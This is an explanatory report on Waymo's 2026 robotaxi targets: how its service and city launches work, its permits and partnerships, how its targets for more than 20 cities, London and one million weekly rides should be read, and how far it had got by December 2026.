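# Waymo's 2026 expansion targets: more than 20 cities, London and one million weekly rides

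## What is Waymo, and how does it bring driverless rides to a city?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis that customers hail through an app. It began in January 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and took its present name in December 2016. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns most of it. Its co-chief executives are Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov. Mawakana is a lawyer and was previously Waymo's chief operating officer. Dolgov is an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Stanford University and Toyota before joining the Google project.

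Waymo sells driverless rides, which have no human driver or supervisor in the car. The company calls them "fully autonomous". It has sold them in California since August 2023, according to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that licenses passenger services. For 2026, Waymo planned to serve more than 20 cities, including London, and to provide more than one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of December. A paid ride is a completed trip that a passenger paid for. Waymo counts a metropolitan area, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, as one city, even if it contains many municipalities.

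Waymo was already growing fast before 2026. It provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The weekly number reached 250,000 in April 2025, and the 2025 total was 15 million rides, or about 290,000 a week on average. These are the company's own counts.

### Booking and taking a ride

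In most cities, riders book through Waymo's own app. After creating an account, a rider enters a destination and chooses one of the pickup points shown on a map. The app then shows an estimated fare, the route and the expected arrival times, and the rider confirms the trip. The pickup point and destination must both be inside the service area, the zone where Waymo picks up and drops off passengers. In California, account holders must be at least 18, and younger riders need an adult account holder with them.

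The car arrives showing two letters, by default the rider's initials, on its rooftop sensor dome. The rider unlocks it through the app, or it unlocks when it detects the rider nearby. A screen inside has buttons to start the trip, lock the doors, call support or pull over, which ends the trip early at the next safe stopping place. At the destination, a "pull ahead" button moves the car a little farther if the first spot is inconvenient. Waymo told the regulator that support staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Staff also use the car's speakers to talk to passengers who haven't fastened their seat belts. Cabin cameras let staff look for lost property or check that the car is clean.

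### How the car drives

Waymo's driving system, called the "Waymo Driver", consists of sensors, an onboard computer and software. The sensors include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. External microphones pick up sirens and help locate emergency vehicles. Together, the sensors build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, by day or night, out to about the length of three football fields. The software uses that picture to identify pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles, traffic lights and construction cones.

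The software also has a detailed 3D map of the area. To choose where to pull over, it combines slowly changing information from the map, such as the type of road, with what the sensors detect at that moment, such as an open stretch of curb or a cyclist coming up behind. It also considers the parking rules and the likely effect on traffic.

California's approval for Waymo covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and rain and fog. It excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, or if part of the system fails, the software brings the car to a safe stop. Regulators in more than one state call this a "minimal risk condition" in their permit rules.

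### What remote staff do

When a situation is ambiguous even with good sensors, such as an odd road closure or a truck that may be about to move, the car can send a request to a remote assistance agent. Waymo (2024) compared this to the "phone-a-friend" option on a quiz show. The agent reviews the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself throughout, and its software uses or rejects the advice. The simplest requests are checks on whether a car is empty or clean.

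Most of what the public knows about this work dates from February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent letters to about seven companies questioning their practices. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to supervise each car continuously. A signal between a car and an agent center takes about 150 milliseconds one way if the center is in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if it is abroad.

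According to Waymo's full reply to the senator, which his office published in one file with the truck company Aurora's reply (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), about half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. An Event Response Team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. Its members also have one tool that goes beyond advice. If a car has stopped in the lane of a fast road, they can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at a fixed steering angle, until it reaches the shoulder. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

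Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", and Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Much of the argument has been about whether such staff are "remote drivers", a label Waymo rejects. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) considers that the wrong question and asks whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe.

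No outsider can work out how often a Waymo ride depends on a person, because the company treated the frequency of its cars' requests for help as confidential. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of these requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

### The stages of opening a city

Waymo follows much the same sequence in each new place, and at each stage a wider group of people can get into the car.

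Waymo starts in a new city by mapping the streets and testing its cars with a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who is ready to take over. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that mapping and tests by specialist drivers in the company's first German city were due within weeks of the announcement. During testing, engineers compare the system's driving with a baseline from cities where it already works and adjust the software for any local peculiarities they find. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described such adjustments as "becoming fewer with every city". If that is right, each new city should take less engineering time, which matters a good deal for a company trying to open many in one year.

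Next, Waymo removes the safety driver and offers rides to employees first. Waymo (2026) announced this step in July 2026 for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Quartz (2026) noted that the company gave no date for public rides. Around this time, Waymo also briefs local officials and trains police and fire crews in how to contact the company and move an empty car. By January 2026 it had trained more than 11,500 first responders in California alone.

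Waymo first opens its service to the public by invitation. People sign up in the app to join a waiting list, and Waymo lets them in gradually as it adds capacity. Invited rides began in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, about eight weeks after the July announcement. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

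Waymo then opens the service to anyone with the app. Its count of cities where it serves the public also includes cities where only invited riders can book.

When Waymo opens a city to everyone, the first service area usually leaves out places that people want to reach, so the company enlarges it step by step. In one week of October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Airports and freeways generally come late, and Waymo runs separate driverless tests for each before passengers may use it. Without freeways, a long trip across a spread-out American city can be too slow to be worth taking.

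Waymo's service can also shrink after launch. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways after they drove into construction zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. A spokesperson described freeway operations as "temporarily restricted" in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

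### Dallas as an example

Dallas went through most of this sequence in under a year. In November 2025 Waymo announced that driverless operation there would start within weeks, without public passengers. The first invited riders took trips on 24 February 2026, the same day as in Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* promised new invitations "on a rolling basis" and open service later in the year.

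Open service in Dallas began on 4 August, 23 weeks after the first invitations. By then Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list, according to its *From the road* (2026), published that day. That is roughly 6,500 new riders a week, so the "invited" service was already a sizable public operation.

On 4 August, Waymo was still running driverless tests at the terminals of Dallas Love Field, the airport closer to downtown, and passengers could not yet ride there. It had not begun driverless testing on the freeways, but expected to start "soon" and called that testing the final step before offering freeway routes to the public.

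Waits in other cities were longer or shorter than 23 weeks. San Antonio had its first invited riders on the same February day as Dallas but didn't open to everyone until 14 October, about 33 weeks later. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) of 14 October records that San Diego and Tampa opened that same day, only six weeks after starting in September. San Antonio also had airport rides from the day it opened to everyone, while Dallas did not. Waymo has not explained these differences. The shorter wait in San Diego and Tampa fits its claim that entering a city has become routine, but two cities are weak evidence.

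### Which permits Waymo needs

How soon Waymo can move from one stage to the next depends partly on the state. California is demanding because two regulators have to approve the service. The DMV decides where and under what conditions the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger service and reviews a safety plan that covers, among other things, how riders find the right car and what staff do after a crash. Waymo got its first CPUC approval, for a pilot, in July 2019. The DMV issued Waymo's deployment permit in September 2021, but the CPUC did not approve paid driverless service to the public until August 2023.

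Waymo must go back to both regulators to expand its territory significantly. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a new vehicle model and a much bigger area, including San Diego, Sacramento and more of the Bay Area and greater Los Angeles. Waymo sent the CPUC an updated safety plan on 28 January 2026, and objectors had 20 days to protest. Waymo received permission in mid-August to offer rides in the new areas (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). A week later Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, described San Diego's approval as final.

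Waymo received permission to carry passengers almost nine months after the DMV's decision, although nearly ten weeks of that passed before it filed its plan. The same procedure took about six weeks in spring 2025, when the DMV approved an earlier extension on 17 March and the CPUC followed on 1 May. California's process is slower than other states', and its length is difficult to predict.

Texas requires much less. Until May 2026, a company could run driverless taxis there without any enforceable state authorization, and Waymo began its invited-rider service in Dallas during that period. Under Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law, every company that operates automated vehicles commercially has needed an active authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) since 28 May 2026, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

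To get one, a company gives basic information about itself and certifies that each vehicle meets several requirements, as Dallas Express reported. The vehicle must comply with traffic law, and its driving system with federal law. It must carry a recording device, be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and have a title, registration and insurance. Texas relies on the company's own certification and has no counterpart to the CPUC's review of a passenger safety plan, which allows time for protests. It puts more weight on oversight afterwards, and TxDMV (2026) opened a complaint process through which the public and the police can report serious safety concerns.

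The new rules also produced an official count of vehicles. Waymo had registered 577 in Texas when enforcement began, while its rival Tesla had registered 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

### Uber and Lyft as partners

In some cities, Waymo relies on a partner for part of the service. In Austin and Atlanta, customers can book its cars only through Uber, the ride-hailing app. They order a ride as usual and may get either a Waymo or a human driver. Uber also takes care of the fleet, including cleaning and repairs. The arrangement gives Waymo access to Uber's many existing customers from the first day, and Waymo doesn't need to build its own depot operation.

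Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, has a different role in Nashville, where its subsidiary Flexdrive maintains and charges the cars under an agreement the two companies announced in September 2025. Waymo keeps its direct link to customers because riders book first through its own app, with Lyft's app to follow as the service grows.

Waymo also plans to let riders in Austin and Atlanta hail its cars through its own app when it ends its exclusive arrangement with Uber in January 2028, as Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reported in November. Mawakana called the current experience on Uber a "crapshoot". Until the arrangement ends, Waymo's growth in both cities will depend partly on how many Uber customers the company assigns to driverless cars.

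## What exactly did Waymo promise for 2026?

Waymo set its 2026 targets in a handful of statements between October 2025 and February 2026, most of them by Tekedra Mawakana or on the company's blog. The wording varied enough that the same result in December 2026 could count as a success or a clear miss, depending on which statement is used.

### The statements in order

Waymo announced the ride target first. On 27 October 2025, Mawakana told the audience at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference, "you should expect us to be offering 1 million trips per week" by the end of 2026. O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* that Mawakana was discussing how Waymo balances raising money with eventually making a profit, and argued that the company had to grow. Waymo had not yet given an overall number of cities, but O'Kane listed the places where it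 expected to launch: Washington, Miami, Denver, Dallas, Seattle and Nashville in the United States, and London in 2026.

Waymo gave the city number two months later in a blog post, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). The company said it was "laying the early groundwork" for ride-hailing in "over 20 additional cities in 2026", including Tokyo and London. It also repeated the ride target, saying it had provided more than one million driverless rides a month since the spring and was "on a path to" one million a week by the end of 2026.

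On 2 February 2026 Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion. The announcement, *Accelerating our global growth*, said the company was "laying the groundwork for ride-hailing operations in over 20 additional cities in 2026", again including Tokyo and London. It no longer included the word "early", and it did not mention the one-million target. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, one of the lead investors, looked forward to Waymo's expansion to "20 additional cities and beyond" but did not name a year.

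Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, was vaguer with investors the same week. On the *Q4 earnings call*, he promised that service would soon reach "multiple cities across the US, and in the UK and Japan", but gave no target for the number of cities or rides (Pichai, 2026).

The most specific version of the ride target comes from Mawakana's Bloomberg Television interview on 11 February. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), she said Waymo would pass one million paid weekly rides in the United States by the end of the year. The words "paid" and "US" are in the article's summary of the interview, not in a direct quotation. The article also described a plan to "expand testing and launch new commercial services across 20 cities" at home and abroad. According to the article, Waymo could sometimes go from mapping a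 city to offering paid rides in a few months, but progress would be much slower where a city or state had no rules for robotaxis.

Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, restated both targets on 24 February, when Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando got their first invited riders. In the announcement, she said the company was "on track to serve over one million rides per week" by the end of the year, and called the four cities critical "as we lay groundwork for service in 20+ cities". This time the ride target omitted the words "paid" and "US", and the city target omitted "additional" and "2026".

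### Where Waymo stood in February

On 2 February Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, which had opened about two weeks earlier. The four launches on 24 February brought the number of areas to ten. Waymo put its fleet at about 3,000 vehicles that month, though other counts differ somewhat.

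To get from 400,000 rides a week to one million in eleven months, Waymo would have to increase weekly rides by an average of nearly 9% a month. Weekly rides had risen from 250,000 in April 2025 to a little over 400,000 at the start of February 2026, which is growth of only about 5% a month, and from a much smaller base.

### Twenty cities in total, or twenty more?

If "over 20 additional cities" means cities added to Waymo's existing six, as it seems to, Waymo needed at least 21 new cities, for a total of 27. If "20+ cities" means the whole network, it needed only 21 in total. Waymo had reached ten by the end of February, which left 17 to open on the first reading and 11 on the second.

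Journalists disagreed on whether Waymo meant 20 cities in total or 20 additional ones. Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026) reported that the service would grow to "about 20 metropolitan areas within a year", but quoted Waymo's phrase about additional cities a few paragraphs later. The same article put the existing service at ten cities in one place and at six, Waymo's own number for that date, in another. The trade press had already adopted the larger reading, as in eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*, which had "20 New Cities" in its headline. On the day of the Texas launches, Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) described a goal of "starting service this year in more than 20 cities", which fits a total better than an addition but is still ambiguous.

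Waymo's target was imprecise. It first wrote of "over 20 additional cities" in December, when it served five cities and had not yet launched in Miami. By February it had added Miami to its list of existing cities but kept the same phrase. Taken literally, the phrase meant a total of at least 26 cities in December and at least 27 in February.

The places named for 2026 also suggest the lower total. In February, Waymo expected to start service later in the year in Nashville, Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver, according to Claims Journal. Adding those to the ten cities already served makes 16. Seattle and London, from O'Kane's list, bring the total to 18, and Tokyo brings it to 19, which is close to 20. Waymo may have planned other launches that it hadn't made public (Tampa, for one, came later), but it would have needed eight more to reach the 27 required by the literal wording.

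### Service, or only groundwork?

A company can lay groundwork in a city without carrying passengers there, for example by mapping streets, driving with safety drivers or talking to the local regulator. On this view, Waymo promised preparations and could keep that promise without starting any new service.

The phrase "in 2026" makes that reading harder to accept. According to the December post, Waymo was already laying the groundwork in 2025, so the phrase most naturally refers to the ride-hailing operations that would follow. Bloomberg Law took the goal to mean starting service, and many other readers probably did too. But Claims Journal described a mixture of testing and commercial launches "across 20 cities", which could include cities where Waymo would only test.

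Waymo's website was consistent with this mixed version. In the spring it listed 21 cities as "Up Next", including London, Chicago and New York, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. That number matches "over 20 additional cities". But Waymo could not have been counting on driverless rides in New York City in 2026, because its permit there was for testing with a person at the wheel, and no rules existed for a service without one. Waymo has not confirmed that the 21 cities are the "over 20" in its blog posts, but if they are, the plan included some cities where riders would have to wait beyond 2026.

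The most likely explanation is that Waymo was working on more than 20 future cities and expected to open perhaps a dozen of them during the year, but described the whole group in a sentence that sounded like a launch schedule. That would explain the word "groundwork", the list on the website and the much shorter list of named launches. If so, the headlines about 20 new cities overstated the plan, partly because of the company's phrasing.

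### Which rides count?

The ride target is less ambiguous. Waymo's "rides" and "paid rides" seem to be much the same. The funding announcement reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and ten days later Claims Journal reported about 400,000 paid rides a week in the same six cities. Waymo could still count unpaid rides toward the target, such as those it gives employees before a launch.

Whether to include rides outside the United States would matter only if Waymo carried large numbers of paying passengers there before the end of the year. The February figure covered only American rides, so the fairest comparison would also leave out foreign ones.

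It is also unclear how long Waymo must sustain one million weekly rides. The company's December wording, "every week", suggests a lasting level, but Mawakana's statements are compatible with a single exceptional week, perhaps during the holidays. Mawakana's numbers in interviews can also be approximate. In the Bloomberg interview, the co-chief executive said that Waymo had "quadrupled" its trips in 2025, while the company wrote in its own posts that annual rides had more than tripled.

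### What Waymo said after February

Mawakana gave a figure for weekly rides twice in February. From April on, Waymo and Alphabet mostly reported what Waymo had already done.

In the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) told investors that Waymo had passed 500,000 driverless rides a week and had opened six new cities so far that year, for a total of 11. Pichai didn't mention either target, though Waymo was halfway to both on the smaller reading of the city target. InsideEVs still reported the one-million target when it covered the doubling of weekly rides.

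In July, the Waymo passage in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) covered the arrival of a new vehicle, the Ojai, and gave no weekly ride figure or city count. In September, Waymo announced that Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought its total to 14 cities, but did not relate that number to the 20 it had mentioned in February.

By early October, Waymo was describing its London plans more cautiously. When it announced an insurance partnership with Allianz Partners, it referred to "initial deployment plans in London and Munich" and gave no date for either. A year earlier, it had listed London among its 2026 launches. Waymo was still announcing new places, including Singapore, but for later years or without a firm date.

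There is less evidence for the autumn. FutureSearch, an automated forecasting site, noted that Alphabet gave no weekly ride figure on its 28 October earnings call either. It also cited a TechCrunch report of 17 November in which a Waymo spokesperson put the service at "over half a million trips each week", roughly what Pichai had reported in April. Actual rides may have been well above that minimum, but if Waymo had been close to one million, it would have had good reason to give a bigger number.

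Waymo did not withdraw a target in any of these statements, and it evidently still had large ambitions. In October, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that the company wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, about twice as many as it had then. That report was based on people familiar with the plans, not on a public commitment. Waymo stopped repeating the targets publicly some time after February and has not explained why.

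### How to judge the results

The city target has two reasonable readings, so it needs two tests. Both count only cities where the public can take driverless rides, because a test that counted preparations would be almost impossible to fail. Cities that have only employee rides or cars with safety drivers don't count.

| Target | What Waymo must have done by 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cities, strict reading | Offer driverless rides to the public in at least 27 cities: the six of 2 February and 21 more |
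| Cities, loose reading | Offer driverless rides to the public in at least 21 cities in total |
| London | Carry paying members of the public there without a safety driver |
| Weekly rides | Complete at least one million paid rides in the United States in a single week |

Cities where only invited riders can use the service pass both city tests, because Waymo includes them in its own count. This is generous, and Waymo has at times blurred the difference between invited-only and public service. On 8 July it wrote of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and hail a car. It served 11 cities at that point, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still open only to invited riders, so at most eight were open to anyone.

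London has its own test because Waymo repeatedly singled it out and, according to O'Kane, gave it a launch year. A service limited to invited riders would pass, provided that the passengers pay and nobody sits behind the wheel. Tokyo appeared beside London in the blog posts, but O'Kane did not list it among the launches, so it counts only as one more city if service opens there.

Waymo needs only one week with a million rides to meet its weekly ride target, but outsiders can't check the result independently. Waymo releases national ride figures when it chooses, usually as round numbers. If it reached one million in the last days of December, the public might not learn of it until Alphabet's next earnings call, due in late January or early February 2027.

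## Did Waymo reach more than 20 cities?

Waymo had not reached more than 20 cities by early December 2026. At the end of October it offered driverless rides to the public in 15 American metropolitan areas, and it appears to have opened no others by 6 December. It was six cities short of the 21 it needed on the loose reading of its target, and 12 short of the 27 on the strict one.

### The 15 cities

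| City | First public driverless rides | Stage at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Before 2026 | Open |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Before 2026 | Open |
| Los Angeles | Before 2026 | Open |
| Austin | Before 2026 | Open, through Uber only |
| Atlanta | Before 2026 | Open, through Uber only |
| Miami | January 2026 | Open by early May |
| Dallas | 24 February | Open since 4 August |
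| Houston | 24 February | Open since 20 August |
| San Antonio | 24 February | Open since 14 October |
| Orlando | 24 February | Open by early May |
| Nashville | Between 24 February and April | Probably open by September |
| Denver | 1 September | Invited riders |
| San Diego | 1 September | Open since 14 October |
| Tampa | 1 September | Open since 14 October |
| Las Vegas | 14 September | Invited riders |

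AJC's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026) named the first ten cities on 24 February. Waymo had added Nashville by the time of Alphabet's April earnings call.

In early May, Waymo's help page *Service areas* described Nashville, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio as "gradually adding riders". Orlando and Miami had no such label, so Orlando apparently went from first invitations to open service in about ten weeks. Houston took 25 weeks, and by then Waymo had carried more than 100,000 people from its waiting list there, some of them to World Cup matches.

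Nashville is the least certain entry in the table. Waymo does not seem to have announced a date for opening the service there to everyone. But on 22 September it began offering accounts to 13- to 17-year-olds across 50 square miles of the city, which suggests that most adults could already use it.

News reports made Las Vegas look further along than it was. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported that Waymo would offer rides to "the general public" in its first Nevada service. But five weeks later, on 21 October, Waymo wrote that it would "gradually welcome more riders over time before opening to everyone". Denver also began with selected riders, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). It was not included when San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October.

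### Why other counts differ

On 1 September Waymo counted 14 cities. The same day, in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, the technology blogger Mario Herger (2026) put the number of Waymo's American robotaxi fleets at 15. Two weeks later, in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, Herger (2026) raised his total to 16, while adding Las Vegas to Waymo's own figure gives 15. Neither post lists the areas, but Herger may have split a region that Waymo treats as a single city, such as the Bay Area.

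A total of 13 is also defensible under either of two counting rules. One leaves out Austin and Atlanta, where people cannot book through Waymo's own app. The other counts only open service, which leaves out Denver and Las Vegas and assumes that Nashville is open. If one article says "13 cities" and another says "14", the difference may therefore come from different rules or an older figure rather than a new launch.

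The count of 15 follows Waymo's own rule, which counts metropolitan areas, including those open only to invited riders and those where people book through Uber. Waymo set its target in the same unit, so this is the fairest comparison. Counting municipalities would give a much higher number. For example, the Los Angeles service expanded in October into Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach and Torrance, which are separate municipalities but don't add three cities toward Waymo's target.

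### A fast start and a long gap

Waymo added nine cities after its 2 February announcement, or ten in 2026 if Miami is included. Four opened on a single day in February and four in the first two weeks of September. Waymo opened no new cities between April and September.

Waymo has not explained the gap. It may have been waiting for its new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo said the launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa would bring its "newest vehicle platform" to more riders, and according to Herger, Las Vegas was the first city where Ojais made up most of the fleet. The company also spent part of the summer opening its invitation-only service in Dallas and Houston to the public, which lets many more people ride but does not change the city count.

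To reach 21 cities by 31 December, Waymo would have to open six more in less than four weeks. It has not opened more than four in any month of 2026. The strict target of 27 is out of reach in practice.

Waymo did better against the shorter list of places it had named. Of the six cities that Claims Journal listed in February as due later in the year, four opened: Nashville, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. Waymo (2025) had promised service in Las Vegas "beginning next summer", and it started on 14 September, only about a week before the end of the season. Detroit and Washington had not opened, and neither had Seattle, which O'Kane had listed in 2025.

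### Detroit and Sacramento: allowed, but not open

Waymo was already driving in Detroit without anyone behind the wheel. Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported the start of these tests on 6 October. A month later, Tesla was testing about two dozen robotaxis in the area with human drivers, and neither company had given a date for public service, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026).

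Weather may be a large part of the reason. Most of Waymo's cities are warm, and its California permit excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. According to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), Henry Payne, auto columnist for The Detroit News, said Michigan's changing weather would help show how well Tesla's and Waymo's competing systems work outside the warmer places where they have mostly operated. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar.

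In Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas, Waymo began carrying invited riders eight to ten weeks after announcing that it would remove the safety driver. The same interval would put a Detroit launch in the first half of December, as winter begins, and Waymo could reasonably decide to collect a season of winter driving first. Denver also gets snow, and Waymo may be keeping that service small until it has operated through a winter there, though the company has not said so.

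Sacramento differs because Waymo had permission to carry passengers there but did not use it. In late July, CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that service would probably begin in August, amid concern about how fire and police crews would work around the cars in an emergency. The CPUC approved the service in mid-August. When Waymo announced the decision, it said only that it would offer rides in Sacramento "in the future", according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

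San Diego received the same approval on the same day and had its first invited riders 18 days later. Preparation probably explains the difference from Sacramento. In July, Waymo had named San Diego, but not Sacramento, as one of four cities where it would soon carry employees without a safety driver.

Even in San Diego, the regulator may not have caused much delay. Waymo was still working to expand its permits when it announced the city in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and the CPUC gave its approval nine months later. But Waymo did not need CPUC approval in Denver and Tampa, and it opened there on the same day as in San Diego. Either it held those two back to launch all three together, or it was not ready in any of them before September.

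### Places without a law for driverless taxis

Elsewhere, Waymo could not have sold driverless rides even if its cars had been ready. Mawakana warned in February that progress would be much slower in places without rules for robotaxis.

**New York.** In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services in New York State, only outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February because it did not have enough support in the legislature. Groups representing taxi drivers and transport workers had opposed it, mainly because they expected drivers to lose their jobs. Waymo said it was disappointed and would keep working with the legislature.

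Bloomberg Law called this a "New York Setback" in its headline, but it did little damage to the 2026 target because the proposal excluded New York City, the only place in the state on Waymo's list. The political damage was probably greater, because the governor of a large state had tried to open the market and failed.

Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would begin service in Washington, D.C., in 2026. The District then required a human behind the wheel, and Waymo acknowledged that it needed new rules before it could operate without one. Waymo still had no public service there at the end of October 2026.

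The Washington metropolitan area extends into Virginia, where Waymo has driven its cars with people at the wheel. The state did not yet allow driverless cars, according to Lawler's *Waymo’s cars reach Virginia*. A change in the District's law would therefore cover only part of the area. Reagan National Airport, for example, is in Virginia.

**Seattle.** When Waymo announced its plans for Seattle in September 2025, it said it would offer driverless rides as soon as it had permission. That statement set no date, and journalists tended to omit the condition when they listed Seattle among the launches for 2026.

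Waymo publicly argues for its service mostly on the grounds of safety and access for people who cannot drive. Its September announcement quoted Julia Cardenas, who heads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, on the worry of never knowing whether a driver would "turn away my dog". Removing that worry is a real benefit, and Waymo has collected similar statements from groups for older people and for people with epilepsy. But these benefits do not resolve the objection about jobs, which was central in New York. A driverless taxi company cannot easily answer that objection, because its business is designed to do without drivers.

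### Tokyo, Germany and other places abroad

Waymo had named Tokyo alongside London in its plans, but Tokyo still had no public service by early December 2026. Wessling reported in The Robot Report that Waymo had sent test vehicles there to adapt its system to local traffic patterns and road features. Tokyo was still on Waymo's map of current and future cities in late August. The company has not publicly abandoned the plan, but it has said little about it since February.

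Waymo announced on 25 August that it was coming to Munich, Germany. The city was not part of the February target, and service there had no chance of starting in 2026.

The company has since announced Singapore, Toronto and Madrid as well. For Toronto, it hopes to welcome its first riders in 2028.

### Did Waymo at least lay the groundwork?

If preparations count, Waymo passed easily. In late August its map listed 30 American cities plus Tokyo and London. It served 11 of these 32 places at the time, which left 21 to come, the same number that InsideEVs had found under "Up Next" in the spring. The four launches in September reduced the American part of that list to 15:

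- **In the West:** Sacramento, Portland and Seattle.
- **In the Midwest:** Minneapolis, St. Louis, Chicago and Detroit.
- **In the South:** New Orleans and Charlotte.
- **In the East:** Pittsburgh, Washington, Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Boston.

Together with Tokyo, London and the nine cities opened since 2 February, that makes 26 places beyond the original six. On this reading, "over 20 additional cities" is accurate. But Waymo had already reached that number in the spring, when most of the places on its list had no public service, so it would have met the target without any launches after April.

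Waymo's later announcements give this reading some support. In its Toronto announcement, the company wrote that it was "laying the groundwork" there, the same phrase it had used in February, although it did not expect its first riders until 2028. Evidently Waymo can use the phrase for very early work. Unlike the February announcement, though, the Toronto one included a timeframe for the first rides.

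### Growth inside existing cities

Much of Waymo's expansion in 2026 was in cities it already served. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five of them in about a week. That is more than ten times its 24-square-mile service area in Las Vegas. Lambert compared the addition to Tesla's entire robotaxi zone in Houston.

Three of the five areas were in California. Waymo extended its Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and its San Diego service north through Clairemont and University City to La Jolla. In the Bay Area, it added places in the south, including a connection to the regional rail network at Berryessa station. The CPUC's August decision had allowed Waymo to expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to enter San Diego and Sacramento. That decision has led to service in one new city so far, and it probably also made some of the October growth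 possible.

The other two areas were Nashville, where riders could now travel south as far as the zoo, and Orlando, where Waymo nearly doubled its coverage on the east side.

The number of cities is a poor measure of the size of Waymo's service. Las Vegas counts as one city, the same as Los Angeles or the whole Bay Area, but at launch the cars there ran mainly around the Strip, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. In October Waymo added the city's airport, with pickup zones at both terminals, although only invited riders could use them.

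## Did Waymo start driverless service in London?

Waymo did not start driverless service in London. No company appears to have held a permit to sell driverless rides there by early December 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that three operators hoped to offer them, but none had formally applied by mid-October. Waymo does not seem to have announced an application since.

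### From the announcement to the first tests

Waymo (2025) announced on 15 October 2025 that it intended to offer rides in London "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, through its own app, once it had the necessary permissions. Moove, its fleet operations partner, would help prepare the service. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, welcomed Waymo's plan to come "under our proposed piloting scheme". The scheme was not yet in place, so there was no legal way to launch the service when Waymo announced it.

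Transport Topics' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026* (2025) reported that tests with a safety driver would begin within weeks. But in late January 2026, humans were still driving the roughly 24 Waymo cars in London to collect map data, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Tests with a safety driver were to come next.

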